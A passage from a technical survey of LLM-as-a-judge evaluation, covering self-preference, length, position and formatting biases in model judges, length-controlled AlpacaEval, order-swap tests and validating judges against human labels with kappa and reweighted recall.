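| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
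| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself nearly three places higher than the other judges did, which suggests a stronger bias than Claude Opus 5's. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked it highly.

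On average, D was 1.22 places. The blinded physician review is incomplete, so the study can't show which judge was right about a particular answer. But the judges can't all be right. If they agreed on every ranking, their own answers would fill all eight places and average 4.5, but the average place they gave their own answers was 3.4.

The values for individual judges are less certain. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average, so a careless judge with weak answers would get a positive D even without favoring them. This could explain the small values for the two Qwen models but not the value for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges placed its answers near the middle.

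The choice of measure can reverse the result. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, so by that measure it underrates them. But it ranked its own answers above 94% of their competitors, so it seems to score strictly in general, but less strictly when the answer is its own.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

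Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models by having them choose between answers of similar quality. The models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answer with equal ones, in both orders. Its bias is

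β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs in which other models wrote both answers. It is the share in which the judge twice chose the one that the team had designated in advance.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, at 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it tended to prefer other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others and three showed no clear bias.

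Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Skill at judging didn't guarantee fairness either. Of the 13 models that could identify the better of two very unequal answers at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

The method has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini determine which answers are equal. If they underrate a model's answers, that model will look biased when it correctly prefers its own. Three experts who grouped 1,000 answers by quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which the team had chosen to be difficult. Second, the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences. It includes each pair twice, with each answer designated once, so a judge that prefers long answers gets the same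 baseline as one that prefers short ones. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, the method counts its preference for length as self-preference.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, also found biases in both directions. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged the answers in pairs. The study converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did on average, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the direction of these differences means more than their size.

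GPT-4o underrated its own outputs in 2025, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest self-preference of the eight models in 2026. Testers therefore can't assume that a judge favours its own outputs, or that a result from an older model applies to a newer one.

Stronger models have better reasons to prefer their own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that much of their self-preference was legitimate because their answers were better. When these models gave a wrong answer, however, they favoured it more strongly than weaker models favoured their own wrong answers.

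### Scoring with rubrics

Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no criteria might leave less room for preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this where code could establish the right verdict. For each model, they took the criteria that its outputs had failed and calculated the share that the judge wrongly marked as met. This is the judge's false positive rate for that model, or F. They then compared the judge's own model with unrelated ones:

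self-preference ratio = F for its own outputs / average F for unrelated models' outputs

A judge that wrongly accepts 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. The same formula works when the labels come from humans instead of code.

In one test, 12 judges had to decide whether programs would pass each of 5,685 software tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its error rate on its own programs was 20 times its error rate on other models' programs. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. A judge that makes few errors on other models' programs can have a high ratio without making many errors on its own. For example, error rates of 0.5% on other models' programs and 10% on its own would give a ratio of 20.

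A model that programs well also fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to spot the error. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within four groups of problems, sorted by how hard the programs were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest one, so difficulty explains only part of its self-preference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell to about 1 in the hardest group.

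The effect was much weaker for simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that code can't check, the team used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. A few points can decide how leading models rank. The true bias may be larger, because the reference panel included a judge from every family.

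### Possible causes

A judge can favour its own work without recognising it. A model that misreads "the room next to the lift" when acting as the agent may misread it the same way when judging, and so accept the wrong booking. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that judges may seem to prefer their own answers only because they judge badly on questions they can't solve. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Roytburg and colleagues attribute almost 90% of the self-preference they measured to this kind of uncertainty. The scores are wrong either way, but this explanation suggests that giving a judge better evidence or a reference answer would help more than anonymising the outputs.

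Evidence is mixed on whether judges prefer their own outputs because they recognize them. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges better at identifying their own outputs showed more self-preference. But if recognition were the main cause, telling judges which model wrote each answer should increase the bias. When Ansari and colleagues did this for 200 of the clinical questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

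To separate the effects of labels and content, Chae and colleagues had ten models build story outlines by choosing 20 elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The models wrote no text of their own, so judges couldn't recognize them by their wording. The models then scored their own and one another's unlabeled selections from 1 to 7. Several gave their own selections higher scores, but some of those selections also scored well with other judges. After adjusting for this and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the team found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points. Individual judges' biases varied widely, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge was fair.

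The team then added labels telling the judges who had made each selection. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model", and the effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

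These results seem to contradict those of Ansari and colleagues, but the labels were different. A judge may not recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, while "your own" explicitly attributes the answer to it. The "your own" label is closer to the situation of an agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation.

Familiar wording is another possible cause. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns a high probability. A model's own text usually has low perplexity. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" manner. In one pair of Llama models, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the smaller model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger. Wording therefore seems to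 matter, but some preference remained. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was only weakly linked to perplexity and more strongly linked to output length.

Training data may shape both what a model writes and what it prefers. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The models' DBG scores against each other were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had tuned separately. The lower scores don't prove that the models became fairer, because models with similar training may rate each other's answers as highly as their own and still be biased against a third model.

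### Preference for related models

A tester might try to avoid self-preference by using a different model from the same company as the judge, but the results of Ansari and colleagues suggest that this helps little. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure covers both the model that wrote the answer and its sibling. Combining it with the earlier average of 1.22 gives rough estimates of 1.4 places for the model that wrote the answer and 1.2 places for its sibling.

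Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied 12 models that wrote and scored captions for 4,500 images. They adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, and found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models that reuse parts of its training process. Nine of the 12 scores that four Qwen-based models gave one another were higher than expected. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, so such links can't always be identified from family names. The team couldn't identify the cause because some developers don't disclose their training data.

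Other apparent family effects are less convincing. On HealthBench, two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but four Qwen and Llama judges also overrated it, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Pombal and colleagues interpret the Gemma judges' scores as family preference, but many judges may overrate this model's answers regardless of family.

### What reduces the bias

Hiding the authors' names is easy but does little to reduce bias, since the clinical judges showed nearly all of their bias without seeing names. Changing the scoring criteria didn't help either. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the average bias was 1.26 places.

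Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority verdict. In four models that strongly preferred their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

Studies disagree on whether having the judge reason first reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction from more reasoning effort on simple instructions.

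The evidence for using panels of judges is stronger. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Koyama and colleagues combined five models into one judge, which reduced self-preference on their scale from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone to 0.15. The panel's scores agreed with their main set of human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's did.

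Part of this gain comes from averaging. If one of five judges gives its own agent 4.6 extra points and the others are neutral, the agent's average rises by only 0.9. But the panel can still be unfair to an agent whose developer has no model on it, because that agent gets no bonus.

Agreement between judges does not guarantee agreement with people, as the results of Zhang and colleagues show. They trained a small program to adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten, using the similarity between each answer and the judge's own answer as a sign of possible self-preference. On the second set of prompts, this narrowed the range of self-ratings from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4%, and raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. When the team removed the similarity information, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation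 with human ratings fell to 0.51. The plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a tester who can run all ten judges may not need the correction.

### Evidence from agent runs

Most of these results concern single answers, but *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) evaluates customer-service agents that handle complaints over several turns. After adjustment for differences in how the four judges used the rating scale, each judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. Quality is unlikely to explain this pattern, since the favoured agents can't all be the best. GPT-5 showed the weakest preference for its own family.

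Ansari and colleagues also tested conversations in which the eight models played a doctor and another model played the patient. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, and showed no clear change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight. The models only talked, so the result may not carry over to agents that use tools. A judge that can check the outcome of an agent's actions, such as a booking in a database, has less reason to rely on the agent's wording.

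Studies of agent judges often can't separate self-preference from general leniency. In Im's study, for example, the GPT-4.1 mini judge was lenient, but it scored only conversations by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Without agents from another developer, the study can't show whether the judge was lenient toward all agents or only toward OpenAI's.

A direct test would have several unrelated models act as both agents and judges on tasks with a reliable verifier or human labels. For each judge, the tester would compare how often it passes its own failed runs with how often it passes other models' failed runs of similar difficulty. Repeating the test, first showing judges only the final replies and then the full tool results, would show whether better evidence reduces the preference. The tester also needs separate error rates for each agent to correct the judge's scores.

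## Judges' preference for length, position and style

A judge that seems to favour its own answers may instead favour a feature they share, such as length. Suppose one office assistant replies "The small room is booked for 15:30" and another gives the same fact in three paragraphs with headings. A judge may prefer the three-paragraph reply because it is longer, looks tidier or comes first in the prompt, although it tells the user nothing more.

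### Longer answers can be better

Length bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its length, apart from its quality. A longer answer may also be more complete, so a high score alone doesn't prove bias. People often prefer longer answers too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9% and LLM judges by 17.3%. If the people were responding to useful content, the LLM judges' bias is only the 4.4-point difference, but it is larger if length swayed the people as well.

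When testers already know which answer is better, they can check whether the judge does worse when that answer is the shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this measure:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

If the two groups are equally hard, a judge that ignores length should do about equally well on both. A judge that is right on 85% of the first group and 65% of the second has a length bias of +20 points.

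### Adding words without adding content

Testers can also lengthen an answer without changing its content. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the copy in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten with nothing new in it. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

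Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 50 pairs. Each pair had an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated on it without adding facts. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) included all five judges in a larger study, *Reliability without Validity*, and calculated the correlation between verdicts and differences in length on ordinary chat answers. The table shows both results.

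| Judge | Padding score | Correlation on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlations suggest that length affects none of these judges, but three of them clearly preferred padded answers. Both results can be true because the padded pairs differ in little except length, while ordinary answers also differ in quality, which may decide most verdicts. A preference for length would then matter mainly when two answers are close in quality. A raw correlation near zero could also hide a bias against long answers, because a fair judge should show a positive correlation if longer answers in the sample tend to be better.

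Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found no correlation above 0.011. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but caution that they used only one set of judging instructions. They also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise useful length, using 25 further pairs that matched a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore rewarded length whether or not it was useful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded useful length but slightly preferred answers without padding, by a net six pairs out of 50. That preference may not be a fault. Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict on padded pairs, but a reader could reasonably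 prefer the version without filler.

The direction of length bias therefore differs between judges. The evidence that it also differs between tasks is weaker. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found weak correlations between length and score. Within the same kind of task, the correlation was positive for some models' answers and negative for others'. These raw correlations may reflect the quality of the answers rather than a bias about length.

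In a padding test, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that a small Qwen judge preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language, and they show a difference in the size of the preference, not its direction. To learn how length affects a particular judge on a particular task, a tester needs to run the padding test on that task.

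### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Testers can also correct for length after the judging is done. The best-known method is from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a chatbot benchmark with 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

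This win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its win rate rose to 64.3% when the team told it to answer with as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic model, which adds up several influences and turns the total into a probability:

chance of winning = σ(M + L + T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

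The three terms are

M = θₘ − θ_b

L = φ × tanh(d / s)

T = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

M is the general difference in strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In L, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less as the gap grows. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. In the task term T, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

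The team first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. It then fits the other values separately for each tested model, choosing the ones that best reproduce the judge's recorded preferences. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answers are relatively long, φ is positive.

The last step is to predict what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Then d = 0, so L = 0, and

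corrected win rate = 100 × average over all instructions of σ(M + T)

For example, suppose M = −0.4, T = 0.1 and φ = 1 for one instruction, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the total is −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.1 = 0.46, which gives the model a 61% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.3 and the chance falls to 43%.

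The correction had large effects on the real leaderboard. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and it moved up 20 places. A model based on the much smaller Mistral, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Before the correction, its win rate had been more than twice that of the GPT-4 version.

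Dubois and colleagues found that the corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain some of this improvement (p = 0.07). The result suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did. Arena voters may also like long answers, so the corrected score could still be biased toward length.

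### When length has real value

The correction treats useful length and padding the same way. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more of the question, φ includes that advantage, and setting the length term to zero removes it. Suppose half of the 0.76 in the example came from useful information. A fair correction would remove only the other half, leaving a total of 0.08 and a 52% chance of winning, but the full correction leaves a 43% chance.

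Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes testers want to compare answers as if they were equally long. This assumption is reasonable when models differ mainly in wordiness, but less so when an agent is asked to write a research report, since a longer one may contain more of what the user needs. Checking the report against a list of required facts would reward that content directly.

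Developers can also exploit the correction. The team kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The logistic model then attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The score rose from 3.7% without the correction to 25.9% with it. The published method includes a penalty for large values of φ, which reduced the score to 12.2%.

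Similar corrections can address other biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) adjusts a judge's confidence across many groups of comparisons at once, such as those in which one answer comes from the judge's own model family. It reports smaller errors within these groups and better predictions of human preferences.

### Position and the order-swap test

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. It affects judges that compare two or more answers, but not those that score each run separately. To detect it, the tester asks the judge to compare two answers, then swaps them and asks again. If the judge picks the first answer before the swap, it should pick the second afterwards, since they are the same answer.

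Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, classify the possible results as follows.

| Original order | After the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Consistent |
| Second | First | Consistent |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent |
| First | First | Favours the first position |
| First | Tie (or tie, then first) | Favours the first position |
| Second | Second | Favours the second position |
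| Second | Tie (or tie, then second) | Favours the second position |

They calculate two measures from these results. The formula they publish for the second is longer, but for pairs it reduces to this:

position consistency = consistent pairs / all pairs

preference fairness = (pairs favouring second − pairs favouring first) / all pairs

If a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs, favours the first position in 15 and favours the second in five, its consistency is 0.80 and its fairness is −0.10. Testers need both measures because a judge that favours each position in 20 pairs has a perfect fairness score of 0, even though its verdict depends on the order in 40 of the 100 pairs.

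A verdict can also change at random, so Shi and colleagues repeated identical prompts to measure how often this happened. Random variation didn't explain the position bias of capable judges. The direction of the bias varied between tasks, even for the same judge. Answer length had little effect, but judges were much less consistent when the answers were close in quality. This is partly because the study estimates the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts and counts inconsistent ones as ties, so answers look closer in quality when the judge is often inconsistent.

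Early judges had severe position bias. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs and Claude-v1 on only 23.8%. Claude-v1 was partly responding to the label "Assistant A". When the researchers swapped the labels, it favoured the second position more often than the first.

Current judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Like the lenient judge in Im's study, Qwen was still consistent, giving almost identical verdicts across repetitions (a reliability of 0.992).

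Answer order usually mattered more in harder comparisons. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was about 9% on chat answers and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder set.

Answers that differ but are close in quality test position bias better than identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Soumik used identical pairs and found almost no position bias in five judges, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but even the judges of 2023 called such pairs a tie every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed Soumik's test, had a position bias of 12.5 percentage points in the study by Norman and colleagues.

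### What order swapping corrects

Zheng and colleagues recommend asking the judge for a verdict in both orders and recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of judge calls but prevents either agent from winning just because of its position. Asking once per pair, in random order, avoids the extra calls and balances position bias over many pairs, but leaves individual verdicts unreliable.

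The tie rule's effect on accuracy depends on the data. In Soumik's experiments, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on chat answers from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%.

Much of that loss comes from how the benchmark counts ties. If the judge picks the first answer in both orders, one of its two verdicts is right. A judge asked once would get about half of such pairs right, but the tie rule gets none right because a tie is never the correct answer in LLMBar. The judge is equally able to tell the answers apart under either method. Giving each answer half a win would remove the advantage of position without this loss.

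### Formatting and tone

Formatting affected Soumik's judges more than length did. The study paired plain-prose answers with versions that had the same content but used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. On the scale used for padding, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

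Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. If formatting isn't part of the task, converting all answers to the same format before judging would remove this difference.

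*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite answers without changing whether they were correct. One rewrite gives a plain statement a frustrated tone, and another adds an invented book citation. If the verdict changes, the judge has responded to something other than correctness. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested similar rewrites on human raters, whose ratings of quality did not measurably change. This supports treating a change in the judge's score as bias.

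*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident tone, even in wrong answers, as a known bias of LLM judges, but describes its size only as "variable". In an agent's final reply, "I have booked the small room" sounds better than "I tried to book the small room but could not confirm it", although the second may be the honest report.

### Long answers and long runs

Most research on length bias concerns the final answer, but an agent can make many tool calls and still end with a one-line reply. An agent can influence a judge either by padding the reply or by adding pointless steps, and length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects only for the length of the reply.

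Long runs often deserve low scores, because agents that are stuck keep trying. In *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, success generally fell for all nine models as runs grew longer. If a judge gives long runs lower scores, correcting for length could therefore remove a real difference between agents.

There is some evidence of the opposite preference. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had language models choose the better of two agent runs. When the available tools were irrelevant to the request, judges often preferred an agent that called them anyway to one that answered directly. The team calls this "effort bias". When a tool failed, judges tended to reward agents for retrying, even if they repeated exactly the same call. The team found these patterns by reading the judges' errors and doesn't report how often each one occurred.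 Judges were also less accurate on very long runs, but that could be because long records are harder to follow, not because judges prefer length.

A padding test for runs would give more direct evidence. KC defines one that needlessly repeats steps in a correct run and measures how often the judge prefers the longer version, but it reports results only for text answers. In the meeting-room task, the tester could copy a successful run and insert three identical calendar searches before the booking. The final calendar and the reply would stay the same, so a judge asked only whether the assistant succeeded should give both runs the same verdict. A judge also told to consider efficiency should score the longer run lower. The tester should pad failed runs the same way, because extra steps may persuade a judge that the agent finished work it did not.

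## Validating a judge and correcting its scores

Padding and order-swap tests can show that a judge is biased, but not how many of its verdicts on a particular set of runs are wrong. To estimate that number, a tester can have people label a sample of those runs, then use the same labels to correct the judge's reported success rate.

### Labelling a sample

The tester first writes down what counts as success. For the meeting-room assistant, this might include whether a booking with the wrong title passes. The tester then draws a sample of runs from the agents and tasks that the judge will score. Several people, preferably three or more, label each run without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's labels. They settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion, and the agreed labels become the reference for checking the judge's verdicts.

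Before evaluating the judge, the tester measures how often the people labeling the runs agree with each other. If they often disagree, the instructions are probably unclear, and a mismatch between their labels and the judge's is weak evidence about the judge's accuracy. A tester who uses the labels to improve the judge's prompt also needs a second batch of labeled runs for the final check, because a prompt tuned on one batch will usually do better on that batch than on new runs.

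*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from a course by Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends validating a judge on 30 to 50 human-rated examples. That is enough to expose a badly faulty judge but not to measure its error rates precisely. If 25 of 50 runs succeeded and the judge passed 22 of those 25, its recall is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 96%.

### Agreement beyond chance

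Suppose 80 of 100 runs failed. A judge that always answers "fail" agrees with people on 80% of the runs without examining any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If people pass a share h of the runs and the judge passes a share j, then

pₑ = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

For the judge that always answers "fail", h is 0.2 and j is 0, so pₑ = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more labellers. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect".

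According to Norman and colleagues, testers usually validate judges by plain agreement, which overstates how well the judges can tell good work from bad.

Kappa also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 15% has a kappa of 0.73 on an agent that succeeds in 40% of runs, but 0.33 on one that succeeds in only 5%, even though its error rates are the same. A report should therefore give recall and the false positive rate as well as kappa.

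### Two agreement studies

For MM-ToolSandBox, Apple's benchmark for agents that work from images, Ma and colleagues drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agent configurations. Three experts labelled each run without seeing the LLM judges' verdicts. Any two experts agreed on about 89% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.78, which implies that the experts split two to one on 16 runs. By majority vote, they passed 44 of the 100 runs.

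The team then compared four judges with the majority label. Recall in this table is calculated from the published share of successes that each judge rejected.

| Judge | Agreement (%) | Kappa | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Runs passed (people: 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87 | 0.74 | 93 | 18 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 | 0.71 | 73 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84 | 0.68 | 84 | 16 | 46 |
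| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 0.58 | 59 | 4 | 28 |

Qwen and Claude have similar kappas but make opposite errors. Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge because they preferred rejecting good runs to accepting bad ones. Gemini's pass rate is closest to the human one, but only because its nine wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections nearly cancel out.

Claude accepted 2 of 56 failed runs and 32 of 44 successful ones. Because the sample is small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 1% to 12% for its false positive rate and 58% to 84% for its recall.

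A second judge checked whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly, and its results show why kappa is useful. The judge agreed with the human label on 77 of the 100 runs. But the one person who labelled this part had passed 90 of them, so a judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed more often. Kappa was 0.14, and the judge caught four of the ten faulty simulations.

*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web agents can use a person's browsing history, for example to find a book in the genre the person usually reads. A Gemini 3.1 Pro judge decides whether the final page suits the request, whether the agent applied the user's preferences, and whether it returned to the right page from an earlier session. For each question, the team sampled 50 positive and 50 negative verdicts. Three authors each labelled the same 60 of the 100 cases and divided the other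 40 among themselves.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa among people | Judge's agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the final page suit the request? | 0.87 | 95 |
| Did the agent apply the preferences? | 0.82 | 88 |
| Did it return to the right page? | 0.91 | 97 |

With equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts, chance agreement is always 50%, so a one-sided set of runs can't inflate the result. The judge's kappa on these samples works out at 0.90, 0.76 and 0.94. But overall agreement doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. If all 12 errors on preferences were wrong acceptances, precision would be 76%; if all were wrong rejections, it would be 100%.

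### Sampling by verdict

Sampling runs by the judge's verdict gives precision directly from the labels on the accepted runs. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the number of successes among all the rejected runs, and a sample with equal numbers of each verdict usually doesn't match the proportions of accepted and rejected runs in the full set.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 runs and passes 100. The tester labels 50 from each group.

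| Judge's verdict | Runs labelled | Successes among them | All runs | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 46 | 100 | 92 |
| Fail | 50 | 4 | 900 | 72 |

Precision is 92%, because 46 of the 50 sampled runs that the judge accepted were successes. Recall is 56% (92 of 164) after reweighting to all 1,000 runs. The unweighted sample puts recall at 92% (46 of 50 successes) because it underrepresents the rejected group, which is nine times as large as the accepted group. Reweighting also lowers the false positive rate from 8% to about 1%.

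Reweighting makes the estimate sensitive to a few labels, because each success among the labelled rejections stands for 18 runs. If the annotators had found two such successes instead of four, the estimated recall would have been 72%. A simple random sample needs no reweighting, but it may contain too few successes to measure recall if they are rare. Testers should publish the counts for each verdict whichever method they use.

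### What the judge and the annotators both miss

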